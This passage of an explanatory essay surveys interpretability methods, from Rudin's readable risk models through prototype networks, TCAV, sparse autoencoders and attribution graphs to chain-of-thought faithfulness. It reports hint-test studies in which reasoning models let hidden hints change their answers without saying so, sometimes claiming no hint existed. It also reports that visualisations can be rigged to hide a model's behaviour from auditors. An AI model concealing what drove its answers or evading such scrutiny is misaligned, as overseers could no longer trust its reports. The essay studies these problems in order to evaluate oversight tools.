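With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is included only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Older programs add conditions one at a time and may end up with 200 when five would be enough. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out large groups of lists at once. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

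A short model also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of 130-item questionnaires will contain at least one error, and Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes decided bail. Neither COMPAS nor the three-rule model considers how serious the current charge is. A judge can see this omission in the three rules and allow for it, but Rudin suspects that many judges who use COMPAS don't know about it.

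Comparisons with COMPAS are weak evidence, though, that readable models can be as accurate as complex ones. Experts designed COMPAS by hand from surveys, and Rudin herself says it would probably count as readable if its owner published it. Beating it is therefore more an argument against secrecy than against complexity. The studies she cites that compare standard machine-learning methods with readable ones are better evidence. They found roughly equal accuracy for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending. This may be because nobody can predict arrests very well from such records, which would leave little room for a complex model to be more accurate than a simple one.

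Scoring systems are a second readable form. Doctors have long written them by hand, giving a patient a few points for each sign and looking up the total. RiskSLIM, another program from her group, chooses the items and the whole-number points by solving an optimisation problem much like the one above. In its model for arrest within three years of release, being 18 to 24 adds a point, being 40 or older subtracts one, and three items about earlier arrests can add one each. The total converts to a risk:

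| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with no earlier arrests has a total score of 1 and a predicted risk of 50.0%, while a 45-year-old with none has a predicted risk of 11.9%. Anyone can redo the sum or dispute an item in it.

Additive models are more flexible. They replace the points with curves:

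score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(years in job) + …

Each curve can bend to fit the data, and a loan officer can look at a plot of it. The contributions for one applicant are the terms the model itself added up, so a tool like SHAP isn't needed to estimate them. But the effect of debt can't depend on income unless the developer adds a joint term for the pair, and a model soon becomes unreadable as joint terms accumulate.

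In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the explained black boxes. This is better evidence than the COMPAS case because the black boxes were real machine-learning models and the organisers had expected them to be necessary.

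She has also seen readability make a model more accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The large improvements came when the team could read the results, notice false assumptions about how the data were generated, and reprocess the data.

Rudin suggests that simple models often do as well as complex ones because a limited amount of data usually leaves many different models almost tied for best. She calls these the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. She offers this as a conjecture, and it doesn't guarantee that a simple model will do as well on a particular task. Even when such a model exists, finding it can be computationally hard and requires people who know the field.

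Companies have little reason to look for readable models, because it is hard to charge per prediction when the whole model is three rules that fit on a card. Rudin therefore considers a law that would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Those reports would test, case by case, her claim that readable models can match black boxes in accuracy.

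### Readable parts of an image

Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for what she calls structured data with meaningful features, such as age, debt or number of arrests. A pixel means nothing on its own, and she accepts that a short formula over pixels would make no sense and that deep networks are much better at vision than other methods. For images, designers therefore have the more modest aim of keeping a deep network and making its last steps readable.

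BagNet, a design from 2019, does this by limiting what the network can see at once. It takes many small overlapping squares of the image, scores each square for each class without any information from the others, and averages the results:

score for a class = average over squares of (evidence for the class in that square)

The final score is calculated entirely from the numbers in this map. Unlike a cell in a Grad-CAM map, each square gets its number from its own pixels alone. If the corner with the side marker contributes most of the score for pneumonia, the evidence came from that marker.

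A model that scores each small square of an image separately cannot use relationships between distant parts. Doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest, and no small square contains both. The network that scores each square is also no easier to interpret than before. A square of lung could score high because it reveals which hospital the image came from, and the map of scores would still look plausible.

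ProtoPNet tries to supply a reason as well as a place. Rudin, who helped to design it, started from how experts explain a difficult identification to each other: they point to parts of the picture and say what each part resembles. During training, the network picks out parts of training images as prototypes, such as a typical blue jay's head or its feathers. For a new image, it compares every patch with every prototype and keeps the best match for each:

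sⱼ = highest similarity between prototype j and any patch of the image

score for class c = Σ w(c, j) × sⱼ

The weight w(c, j) sets how much prototype j counts towards class c. In one example, the network identifies a clay-coloured sparrow by matching its head, throat, feathers and underside to those of sparrows in the training photographs. A birdwatcher can see each pair of matched patches and how much the match added to the score for that species.

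The network computes a list of numbers for each patch and treats two patches as similar when their lists are close. Hoffmann and colleagues argued in 2021 that patches matched this way may not look alike to people. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, show examples of this, and of prototypes that mark irrelevant background. They also found that the usual way of drawing a prototype can make it look more sensible than it is. ProtoPNet draws a rectangle around the active area, and when that area is scattered over the background, the rectangle may include the bird as well. The user then sees the bird marked even though the calculation had little to do with it. Davoodi and colleagues outlined the most active pixels instead.

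Defenders can answer that an odd prototype is useful because it reveals a fault. The prototypes belong to the whole model, so a developer can review them before anyone uses it and fix problems such as a prototype that shows a patch of background. Several later designs also try to prevent such faults. SPARROW pushes prototypes to differ from one another and to stay close to real image parts, and ProtoPool favours prototypes that respond strongly in one place and weakly elsewhere, to keep them off the background. These changes help with prototypes that visibly mark the wrong thing. They help less when two patches of lung look alike to a radiologist but the network matches them because the same scanner took both films. Rudin believed that with a readable model, the problem in the X-rays of Zech and colleagues would have been noticed. That is plausible for the lettering on the films, but not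 for differences spread across the whole picture.

### Named concepts, and a correction

A concept bottleneck model classifies an image in two steps. One network scores the image on a list of named concepts that people have chosen, and a second, usually simple, model computes the class from those scores alone. To train the first network, someone has to label images with the concepts as well as the class.

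Take an invented model for pneumonia with three concepts, each scored from 0 to 1:

score = −2 + 2.5 × clouding + 1.5 × visible airways in the clouding − 2 × shrunken lung

For one film, the network gives clouding 0.9, visible airways 0.2 and shrunken lung 0.1. The score is −2 + 2.25 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.35, which converts to a probability of 59%, and the software flags pneumonia. A radiologist sees that the third value is too low, because the lung has clearly lost volume, which suggests that part of it has collapsed. She changes 0.1 to 1. The score falls to −2 + 2.25 + 0.3 − 2 = −1.45, the probability falls to 19%, and the software removes the flag.

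Nobody can correct a saliency map in this way, so a radiologist who disagrees with the output can only reject it. With this kind of model, she can supply the one thing she knows, and the model recalculates its output.

The correction makes sense only if the concept score measures what it is named for. If the developer trains both stages together to get the diagnosis right, the first network can use the clouding score to pass on other information, such as which hospital took the film. On two films with no clouding, it might give 0.05 to the one from NIH and 0.45 to the one from Mount Sinai. Anyone who checks the concept with a cut-off of 0.5 will count both as correct, and a radiologist who inspects the concepts will see nothing suspicious. Yet the second film's score for pneumonia is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.0 higher because of the hospital.

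One remedy is to train the concept network first, on concept labels only, and then freeze it. Another is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before the second stage, which would then receive identical inputs for the two films in the example. Both make it harder for the concept scores to carry extra information, but both can reduce accuracy, because the diagnosis must now come from the listed concepts, and three concepts are unlikely to cover everything a radiologist uses. Developers can recover some of that accuracy by also passing a few unnamed values to the second stage, but then the final step is no longer readable. Neither remedy reveals how the first network recognises clouding. If cloudy films came mostly from one scanner, the network may have learned to recognise the scanner instead. A direct test would be to swap side markers, as DeGrave and colleagues did, and see whether the concept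 scores change.

### What readability costs

Rudin reported that the prototype networks trained so far, which use her own group's design, were about as accurate as the networks they were based on. When Davoodi and colleagues trained six prototype networks on a dataset of 196 car models, five reached at least 70% accuracy, but ProtoPool reached only 49.53%. They used the same small base network for all six and mostly kept the settings in the published code, so ProtoPool's low score may be due to poor tuning. They didn't set out to measure any loss of accuracy compared with an ordinary network.

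A more recent measurement comes from document question answering, a harder task than naming a bird. A model receives a picture of a page and a question about it, such as which university is named on the letterhead, and has to write the answer. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoExVQA, a system that answers in stages. It first produces a heat map of the areas relevant to the question, then draws a box where it predicts the answer will be, and finally reads the answer from the box alone. One variant blacks out the rest of the page, and the other crops the page to the box and enlarges the result.

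The table compares it with an opaque model, Pix2Struct, and an earlier self-explaining one, DocVXQA, on two collections of documents. Text match runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for small spelling differences.

| System | Text match, DocVQA | Text match, PFL-DocVQA | Accuracy, PFL-DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct (opaque) | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| DocVXQA | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| CoExVQA, cropped | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
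| CoExVQA, blacked out | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

On PFL-DocVQA, the best self-explaining system, CoExVQA, gets 61% of answers right, well below the 80% for the opaque Pix2Struct. Part of this gap may have nothing to do with interpretability, since Pix2Struct divided each page into 4,096 patches and CoExVQA into only 512. Indrehus and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks with more data, because it is smaller on PFL-DocVQA, which is about six times larger than the other dataset, but two datasets are weak evidence for a trend.

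Another of their experiments shows that the loss arises because the system has trouble finding the right area of the page. Given the correct box on DocVQA, the cropped version scored 0.87, well above the opaque model's 0.77, so reading from a small area is no handicap and may even help. The boxes the system chose itself were on average almost 20 times too large and still covered only 37% of the correct area. Better localisation could therefore recover much of the lost performance, which would support Rudin's position, though it may be hard to achieve.

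The box constrains the last stage, which receives nothing from outside it. A user who finds the answer missing from the box knows that something went wrong. The heat map deserves less trust. Indrehus and colleagues trained it to resemble the relevance scores of ColPali, a separate tool for searching documents, so it would tend to look right whatever the later stages did with it. They report that masking experiments confirm that the model relies on the evidence it marks, but they were testing their own model. The box also doesn't explain why the system chose to read the answer from that spot, a choice it made with access to the whole page.

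### A language model with a concept layer

Guide Labs has applied the same idea to a language model. Its release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, describes a model with about eight billion weights and a concept module, which expresses the model's internal values in terms of concepts before the model picks the next token, or piece of text. The company claims that it can trace any token to the preceding text, to concepts a person can understand, and to the training data.

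Guide Labs reports that on text held out from training, over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. It also reports that its model has a better average on standard tests than LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, despite using less computing power for training, and that its results are "within range" of models that used two to ten times as much. LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B both date from 2023, so they are easy to beat. To measure how much the concept module hurts performance, someone would have to train an ordinary model of the same size on the same data.

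The 84% measures how much passes through the module, not whether each concept's name fits what the model uses it for. This makes the figure hard to interpret, and concept bottlenecks in general have the same problem. A forum user raised it soon after reading the company's account, in a post also titled *Steerling-8B*. As the user understands the design, training rewards the model for making its concept values agree with human labels. That could teach it to produce values that look right while the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This is an outsider's reading of a blog post, and the user asked to be corrected if it was wrong. The right way to test the concern is to change one concept at a time and check that the text changes as the name would predict.

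Outsiders can do some of this with the weights Guide Labs has released and the accompanying notebooks, which compute how much concepts and parts of the input contributed to an output. But the release doesn't directly support tracing an output to the training data, so other researchers can't use it to check the claim that this is possible. It also leaves out the training code they would need to train a version without the concept module for comparison.

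## The case for explaining a network's internal features

A saliency map shows which parts of an input the network relied on, but not what it detected there. A concept bottleneck model names the concepts behind its decision, but the network that scores those concepts is as hard to interpret as any other. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability think an explanation has to describe what the values inside the network represent and how earlier values produce later ones.

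In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Chris Olah compares understanding a network to working out a program that has variables such as is_wheel, is_window and is_car, but no visible code for computing them. The weights are the code, but nobody can interpret a weight without knowing what the two units it connects respond to, so he proposes to understand the units first. *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) bases this approach on three claims: networks contain meaningful features, interpretable circuits connect them, and similar features and circuits appear in different models. Researchers dispute even the first claim. According to *Curve Detectors*, a later article in the same series, the dispute matters because people might be able to reverse-engineer a whole network if every unit and circuit were meaningful.

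Attribution methods explain a network's output in terms of its inputs, not its internal features. Integrated Gradients, for example, is designed to give the same explanation for two networks that always produce the same outputs from the same inputs, even if they work differently inside. Someone who wants to know how each network reaches its output needs a different explanation for each. This problem arises less often with credit models, because their inputs, such as income and debt, already have names.

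### Pictures made to excite a unit

A unit here is one of the patterns that a convolutional layer detects, and its activation is the average of its feature map. Feature visualisation generates a picture that activates the unit strongly. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, made the best-known version. The software starts from random noise, computes how the activation depends on each pixel, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. These are the slopes of a gradient saliency map, except that the software now uses them to change the image. It looks for the image x that maximises:

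a(x) − λ × R(x)

where a(x) is the activation, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Without such a constraint, the resulting image is usually a mess of very fine patterns. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization* describes how researchers repeatedly adjusted the method to remove these patterns, although networks respond strongly to them. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, lists common remedies, such as shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each step. These remedies make the image readable, but it then depends partly on what people can read as well as on what excites the unit.

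Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses pictures generated from GoogLeNet, an image network also called InceptionV1, to describe layers that detect edges, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. Generated pictures could also separate things that occur together in photographs. If a photograph that activates a unit shows both a dog's eye and its whole face, nobody can tell which of them the unit responds to, but a generated picture might contain only the eye. Similarly, a generated X-ray that shows a drain but no collapsed lung would suggest that a unit responds to the drain.

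### What people learn from the pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared generated pictures with the photographs that activate a unit most. Ten people saw one kind or the other as a reference for a GoogLeNet unit, then picked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with generated pictures and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, photographs again helped more, and experts did no better than lay people.

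In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim that generated pictures isolate the cause of a unit's response, which the earlier test didn't address. The participants were 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. Each trial showed two copies of a photograph, with a square covering a different part of each, and asked which copy activated the unit more. If the pictures show what causes the response, people should be able to use them to tell which square reduces it more.

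| References shown | Crowd workers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Generated pictures | 67% |
| Photographs and other alternatives | 66–67% |

The seven-point gain over no references is real but small, and photographs gave about the same gain. A rule that ignored the references and always chose the copy with the main object uncovered reached 63%. The two researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. The squares all had the same size and shape, so they couldn't always cover exactly what mattered, and a finer test might show a larger benefit.

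GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and larger networks might have clearer units because they have more units to spread features over. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found no sign of this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They repeated the first kind of test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. People did worse on the two newest designs than on GoogLeNet. Photographs helped more than generated pictures in every network where the team compared them.

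Those questions used the photographs with the most extreme activations in the collection. When the team used slightly less extreme ones, at the 99th percentile, people's accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with generated pictures. So people had mostly learned to recognise a unit's strongest responses, but a network also uses moderate ones, which are mostly what a doctor's films will produce.

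### The same picture from different units

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can change, almost at will, the pictures generated to show what its units respond to. They added a small classifier to GoogLeNet that tells photographs from generated pictures, which is easy because the generation starts from noise. When the network processed photographs, one unit still responded to feathers. During visualisation, the added parts replaced its response with another unit's, so the picture showed a doughnut. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, the team made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly identical pictures without any loss of accuracy. A company could in principle use these methods to hide part of a model's behaviour from a regulator,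 although the researchers don't know whether anyone would.

They then checked an unaltered GoogLeNet. If a generated picture for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for generated pictures resembled those for photographs of the same class about as little as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in early layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat has different textures from a photograph, but the mismatch extended to layers that supposedly detect parts of objects.

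Better pictures would not fully solve the problem, because a maximum says little about the rest of a function. Take two invented units that respond to one brightness value x between 0 and 1:

f(x) = x

g(x) = max(0, 100x − 99)

Two units can both have the value 0 at x = 0 and their highest value, 1, at x = 1. Pictures of these two extremes could be identical, yet at x = 0.9 the first unit could give 0.9 and the second 0. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the extremes can't guarantee a better prediction of a unit's value than guessing halfway between the highest and lowest values. A user who knows much more about the function can do better. Real units may also be more predictable than the worst case, as the above-chance scores in the human tests suggest. Geirhos and colleagues accept using the pictures to find ideas but not to confirm them, and they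 advise against using them to audit someone else's model.

### Testing for a named concept

Another approach starts with a concept and looks for it in the network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method as TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of testing whether the concept "woman" mattered to a "doctor" score. In the Grad-CAM experiment on doctors and nurses, the researchers had to infer this from maps that marked faces and hair.

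Suppose a developer suspects that a classifier for collapsed lungs relies on chest drains. She collects some films with drains and some random films, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A simple linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the films with drains. Next she takes a film x, with activations f(x), and measures how the score h changes when the activations move slightly in that direction:

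S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h · v

If the layer had only two units, with slopes of 3 and −1 and v = (0.6, 0.8), then S would be 3×0.6 − 1×0.8 = 1.0, so a little more "drain" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of films of the class for which S is positive:

TCAV = (number of films in the class with S > 0) / (number of films in the class)

A random set of films also produces a vector, which may get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random films for comparison, and drop the concept if its scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

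The method needs no retraining, and the concept doesn't have to be a label in the training data. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to find that "arms" mattered to a network's "dumbbell" class. The team found that "female" was highly relevant to "apron". For a model that grades eye damage from diabetes, the method gave a type of aneurysm a fairly high score for mild cases, although doctors associate it with a more serious grade. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell it to give the aneurysms less importance.

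To check the scores against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained networks on captioned photographs, some with the wrong caption, then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched that reliance. Fifty crowd workers used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The comparison somewhat favours TCAV, because no crowd worker had to interpret its scores.

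TCAV shares some weaknesses of the slopes and concept vectors it uses. S is a slope, so it can be zero where the network's score has levelled off. The TCAV score counts only the sign of S, so a concept that raises the network's score very slightly on every film gets the maximum of 1. A concept's vector may also capture things other than that concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because CEOs wear suits and ties. If most of the developer's films with drains came from one hospital, her vector could represent that hospital's scanner. She also has to think of the drain before she can test for it.

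### Concepts with a place in the image

TCAV gives one number for a class and doesn't show where the concept appears in an image. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines concept vectors with saliency maps. It uses a language model to list typical attributes of a class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a separate tool to find and outline each attribute in photographs. The concept vector is the average activation for outlined pieces that show the attribute, minus the average for pieces that show other attributes.

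For a new photograph, the software weights the network's feature maps by the vector, much as Grad-CAM weights them by slopes, and gets a map of where the concept occurs. It multiplies this map by an attribution for the class, so only places where the concept is present and also counted towards the class stay bright. Finally, it blanks out the concept's area and measures the relative fall in the class's probability p:

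weight of the concept = (p − p without the concept) / p

If blanking out the beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.90 to 0.45, the beak gets a weight of 0.5. The final map is the weighted sum over all the concepts.

On ResNet-50, a common image network, ConEx's maps did better than Grad-CAM's when the team revealed or deleted pixels in order of importance. ConEx scored 59.11 on insertion, compared with 54.81 for Grad-CAM, and 8.49 on deletion, where lower is better, compared with 12.74. It beat the best rival method by only about one point on each test. Because deletion tests can mislead, the team also used a benchmark with birds whose parts testers can change in a controlled way, and ConEx again came first.

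In one study, 58 people each saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and had to match it to one of five candidate explanations. They were right 72.13% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.47% for ACE and 34.32% for MCD, two earlier methods that find concepts automatically. This is good evidence that people can recognise the concepts, but it doesn't show that they can predict the model's mistakes.

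The way ConEx chooses concepts could also hide the faults a developer most wants to find. A language model asked to describe a wolf will probably mention fur and ears. ConEx then selects concepts partly by how well they cover the object itself, so it is unlikely to keep snow in the background. Elisha and colleagues hope that using concepts people recognise will reduce the influence of such accidental cues on explanations, but a faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on snow has to include the snow. So far, ConEx produces full maps only for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, it gives concept scores without locations.

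### Finding features without naming them first

Single units may be the wrong thing to study. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a summary of *Zoom In*, mentions units that combine cars and dogs. Researchers call this superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction across several units. Superposition might partly explain the poor results in the human tests, which Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge assumed one feature per unit.

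A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to recover those directions. It takes a layer's activations a, which may be a few thousand numbers, and turns them into a much longer list z of feature values, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = max(0, W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise:

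‖a − â‖² + λ × Σ|zᵢ|

The first term, the reconstruction error, is large if the rebuilt activations â differ from the real ones. The second is the sparsity term, which charges for every feature in use. Suppose a layer has two units and a photograph of a dog gives them the values 1.2 and 1.6. Two features, one per unit, could describe this exactly at a sparsity cost of 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8. A single "dog" feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) also describes it exactly, with a value of 2 and a cost of 2. The training favours the single feature. (Developers also have to limit the length of the directions, or the program could reduce the cost by making the values small and the directions long.)

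The method is now used mainly on language models. A feature might respond to mentions of a city or to errors in computer code, and researchers name it by reading the passages that activate it most. As with naming an image unit from its top photographs, the name may fit only the strongest responses. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction, so the list of features always leaves out some of the model's computation. Even a low reconstruction error doesn't prove that the model uses the features as separate parts.

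### From features to circuits

Once researchers know what the features are, they can study the weights that connect them. If a unit for cars has large positive weights from a window detector in the upper part of its area and a wheel detector in the lower part, they can tell that it responds to windows above wheels. *Curve Detectors* reports that every vision model its authors had studied in detail contained units for curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how InceptionV1 detects curves, and rebuilt the algorithm as an artificial network that people can understand. Rebuilding is a demanding test, because a wrong account of the weights would probably produce a network that detects curves badly. However, this test covered only curves, which are much simpler than pneumonia.

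For language models, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, draw attribution graphs. They replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute whose features resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, run one prompt through it, and calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one:

contribution of feature s to feature t = value of s × weight from s to t

The researchers then remove the small contributions and group and name what is left. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label alone, because changing the features had the effect their labels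 implied. The chest X-ray study by Muhumuza and Kalenzi shows why this test matters, since switching off a component that concentrated on printed text rarely changed the diagnosis.

Rudin's objection to explanations that imitate a black box applies here too, because the substitute isn't the model. The Anthropic team includes what the substitute fails to reproduce in the graph as error, so a reader can at least see how much is missing. They also reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only a minority of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small part of what the model does.

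Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders the same year. The team wanted to use a language model's activations to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Simple linear classifiers trained directly on the activations, similar to the ones TCAV uses, did better than classifiers trained on the autoencoder's features, and the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

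Supporters can reply that the task didn't suit the tool. A developer who already knows the concept and has labelled examples can look for it directly. An autoencoder should be more useful for finding a concept nobody thought to label, such as an unsuspected reliance on chest drains. This defence is fair, but supporters still have to show that the features regularly lead to discoveries that simpler methods miss. A partial circuit can also be worth having if it correctly predicts the effect of a change, as in the Dallas example, but it doesn't rule out that the model also does something else.

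### Who can use the results

All these methods need the network's internal activations, and most also need its gradients or weights. A hospital that rents a classifier and sees only its scores can't run any of them. Outside researchers can study models whose weights are public, but they can study a closed language model only if the company that owns it gives them access. An auditor with access has to consider whether someone has manipulated the network in the ways Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated. An applicant refused a loan would learn nothing useful from a list of internal features.

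The main users of these tools are developers with access to the network's weights, or specialists they hire, such as the company Goodfire. A developer can treat a feature as a lead to test. If TCAV suggests that chest drains raise the model's score for a collapsed lung, she can compare its results on patients with and without drains, and collect X-rays taken before treatment to retrain the model.

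## The case for letting a language model explain itself in words

People usually explain decisions to each other in sentences rather than with maps or lists of features, and the listener can ask about anything still unclear. Language models can now give explanations in sentences and respond to follow-up questions, and vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, can do this for images. A radiologist could ask such a model why it rated pneumonia as likely, read that the lower left lung looks cloudy, and then ask why it ruled out a collapsed lung.

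Many researchers already treat a model's chain of thought as an account of how the model works. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought. In 217 of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the text reflecting the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of 35 papers on medical AI. Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should rely on the text this way without further checks.

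### What the text could reveal

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A chain of thought written before the answer can therefore be part of the computation that produces it, much as a person doing long multiplication needs the intermediate results on paper. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well, but also that a model often keeps writing long after its answer has settled. Researchers can test whether a step matters by deleting it. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still answered that the square root of 144 is 12 after researchers removed the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning.

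Even written reasoning that affects the answer leaves out whatever the network computes without writing it down. Many users also see only a summary of the chain of thought. If the summary of an X-ray reading doesn't mention the side marker, the radiologist can't tell whether the reasoning left it out or the summary did.

A justification written after the answer can't have caused the answer. It might still describe the computation correctly, but the model can instead give a standard account of how people solve that kind of problem. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers at Anthropic found that some of its internal features calculated and others worked like a lookup table, including one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying.

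Cited sources are different again, because they lead to something outside the model. If the software fetched a document before writing the answer, the document could have influenced it, though the link alone doesn't show that it did. If the software added the links afterwards, they don't show how the model produced the answer. In either case, a user can open the sources and check the answer against them.

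### The hint test

Researchers rarely know a model's real reasons, so they can't simply compare them with the text. The hint test gets around this by supplying a reason:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in anatomy believes the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changed to the hinted option.
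4. Check whether the explanation acknowledges the hint.

The result is a rate:

faithfulness rate = cases where the text acknowledges the hint / cases where the hint changed the answer

If the hint changes 40 out of 100 answers to the hinted option and the text acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%. The other 60 answers don't count, so the rate doesn't measure how often the hint changes the model's answers.

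Turpin and colleagues made the test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they put the right option in the same position in every example in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave reasons for whatever answer the model had chosen.

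Developers have since trained reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that in some cases the text stated that the question contained no hints. These rates are low, but non-reasoning models seem to do worse. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, 7%.

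*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a much larger version on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The five kinds that added text to the question changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 7,161 of those cases (69.7%). Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its rate.

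DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 74.8% in Young's, almost twice its earlier 39%, but the increase doesn't show that models have become more candid since 2025. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his criterion was broader, and the model itself may have changed. He scored the same answers in two ways and found that the criterion matters a great deal. In one, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program first accepted any text with telltale words such as "professor", and three language models judged the rest.

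| Hint | Acknowledged, by the judge | Acknowledged, by words first |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly all the reasoning mentioned the professor, but the judge often decided that the argument didn't rest on the professor's opinion. A text can mention a cue in passing and still misstate how much it influenced the answer. Researchers have no independent record of that influence, so they can't settle which score is better.

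By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress mention of the hint. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and nobody asked the models what influenced them. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

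According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning text than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic says the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 is a good reflection of what the model then does. This is the company's own assessment, and reasoning that matches later behaviour can still leave out a cause of that behaviour.

### What a missing mention proves

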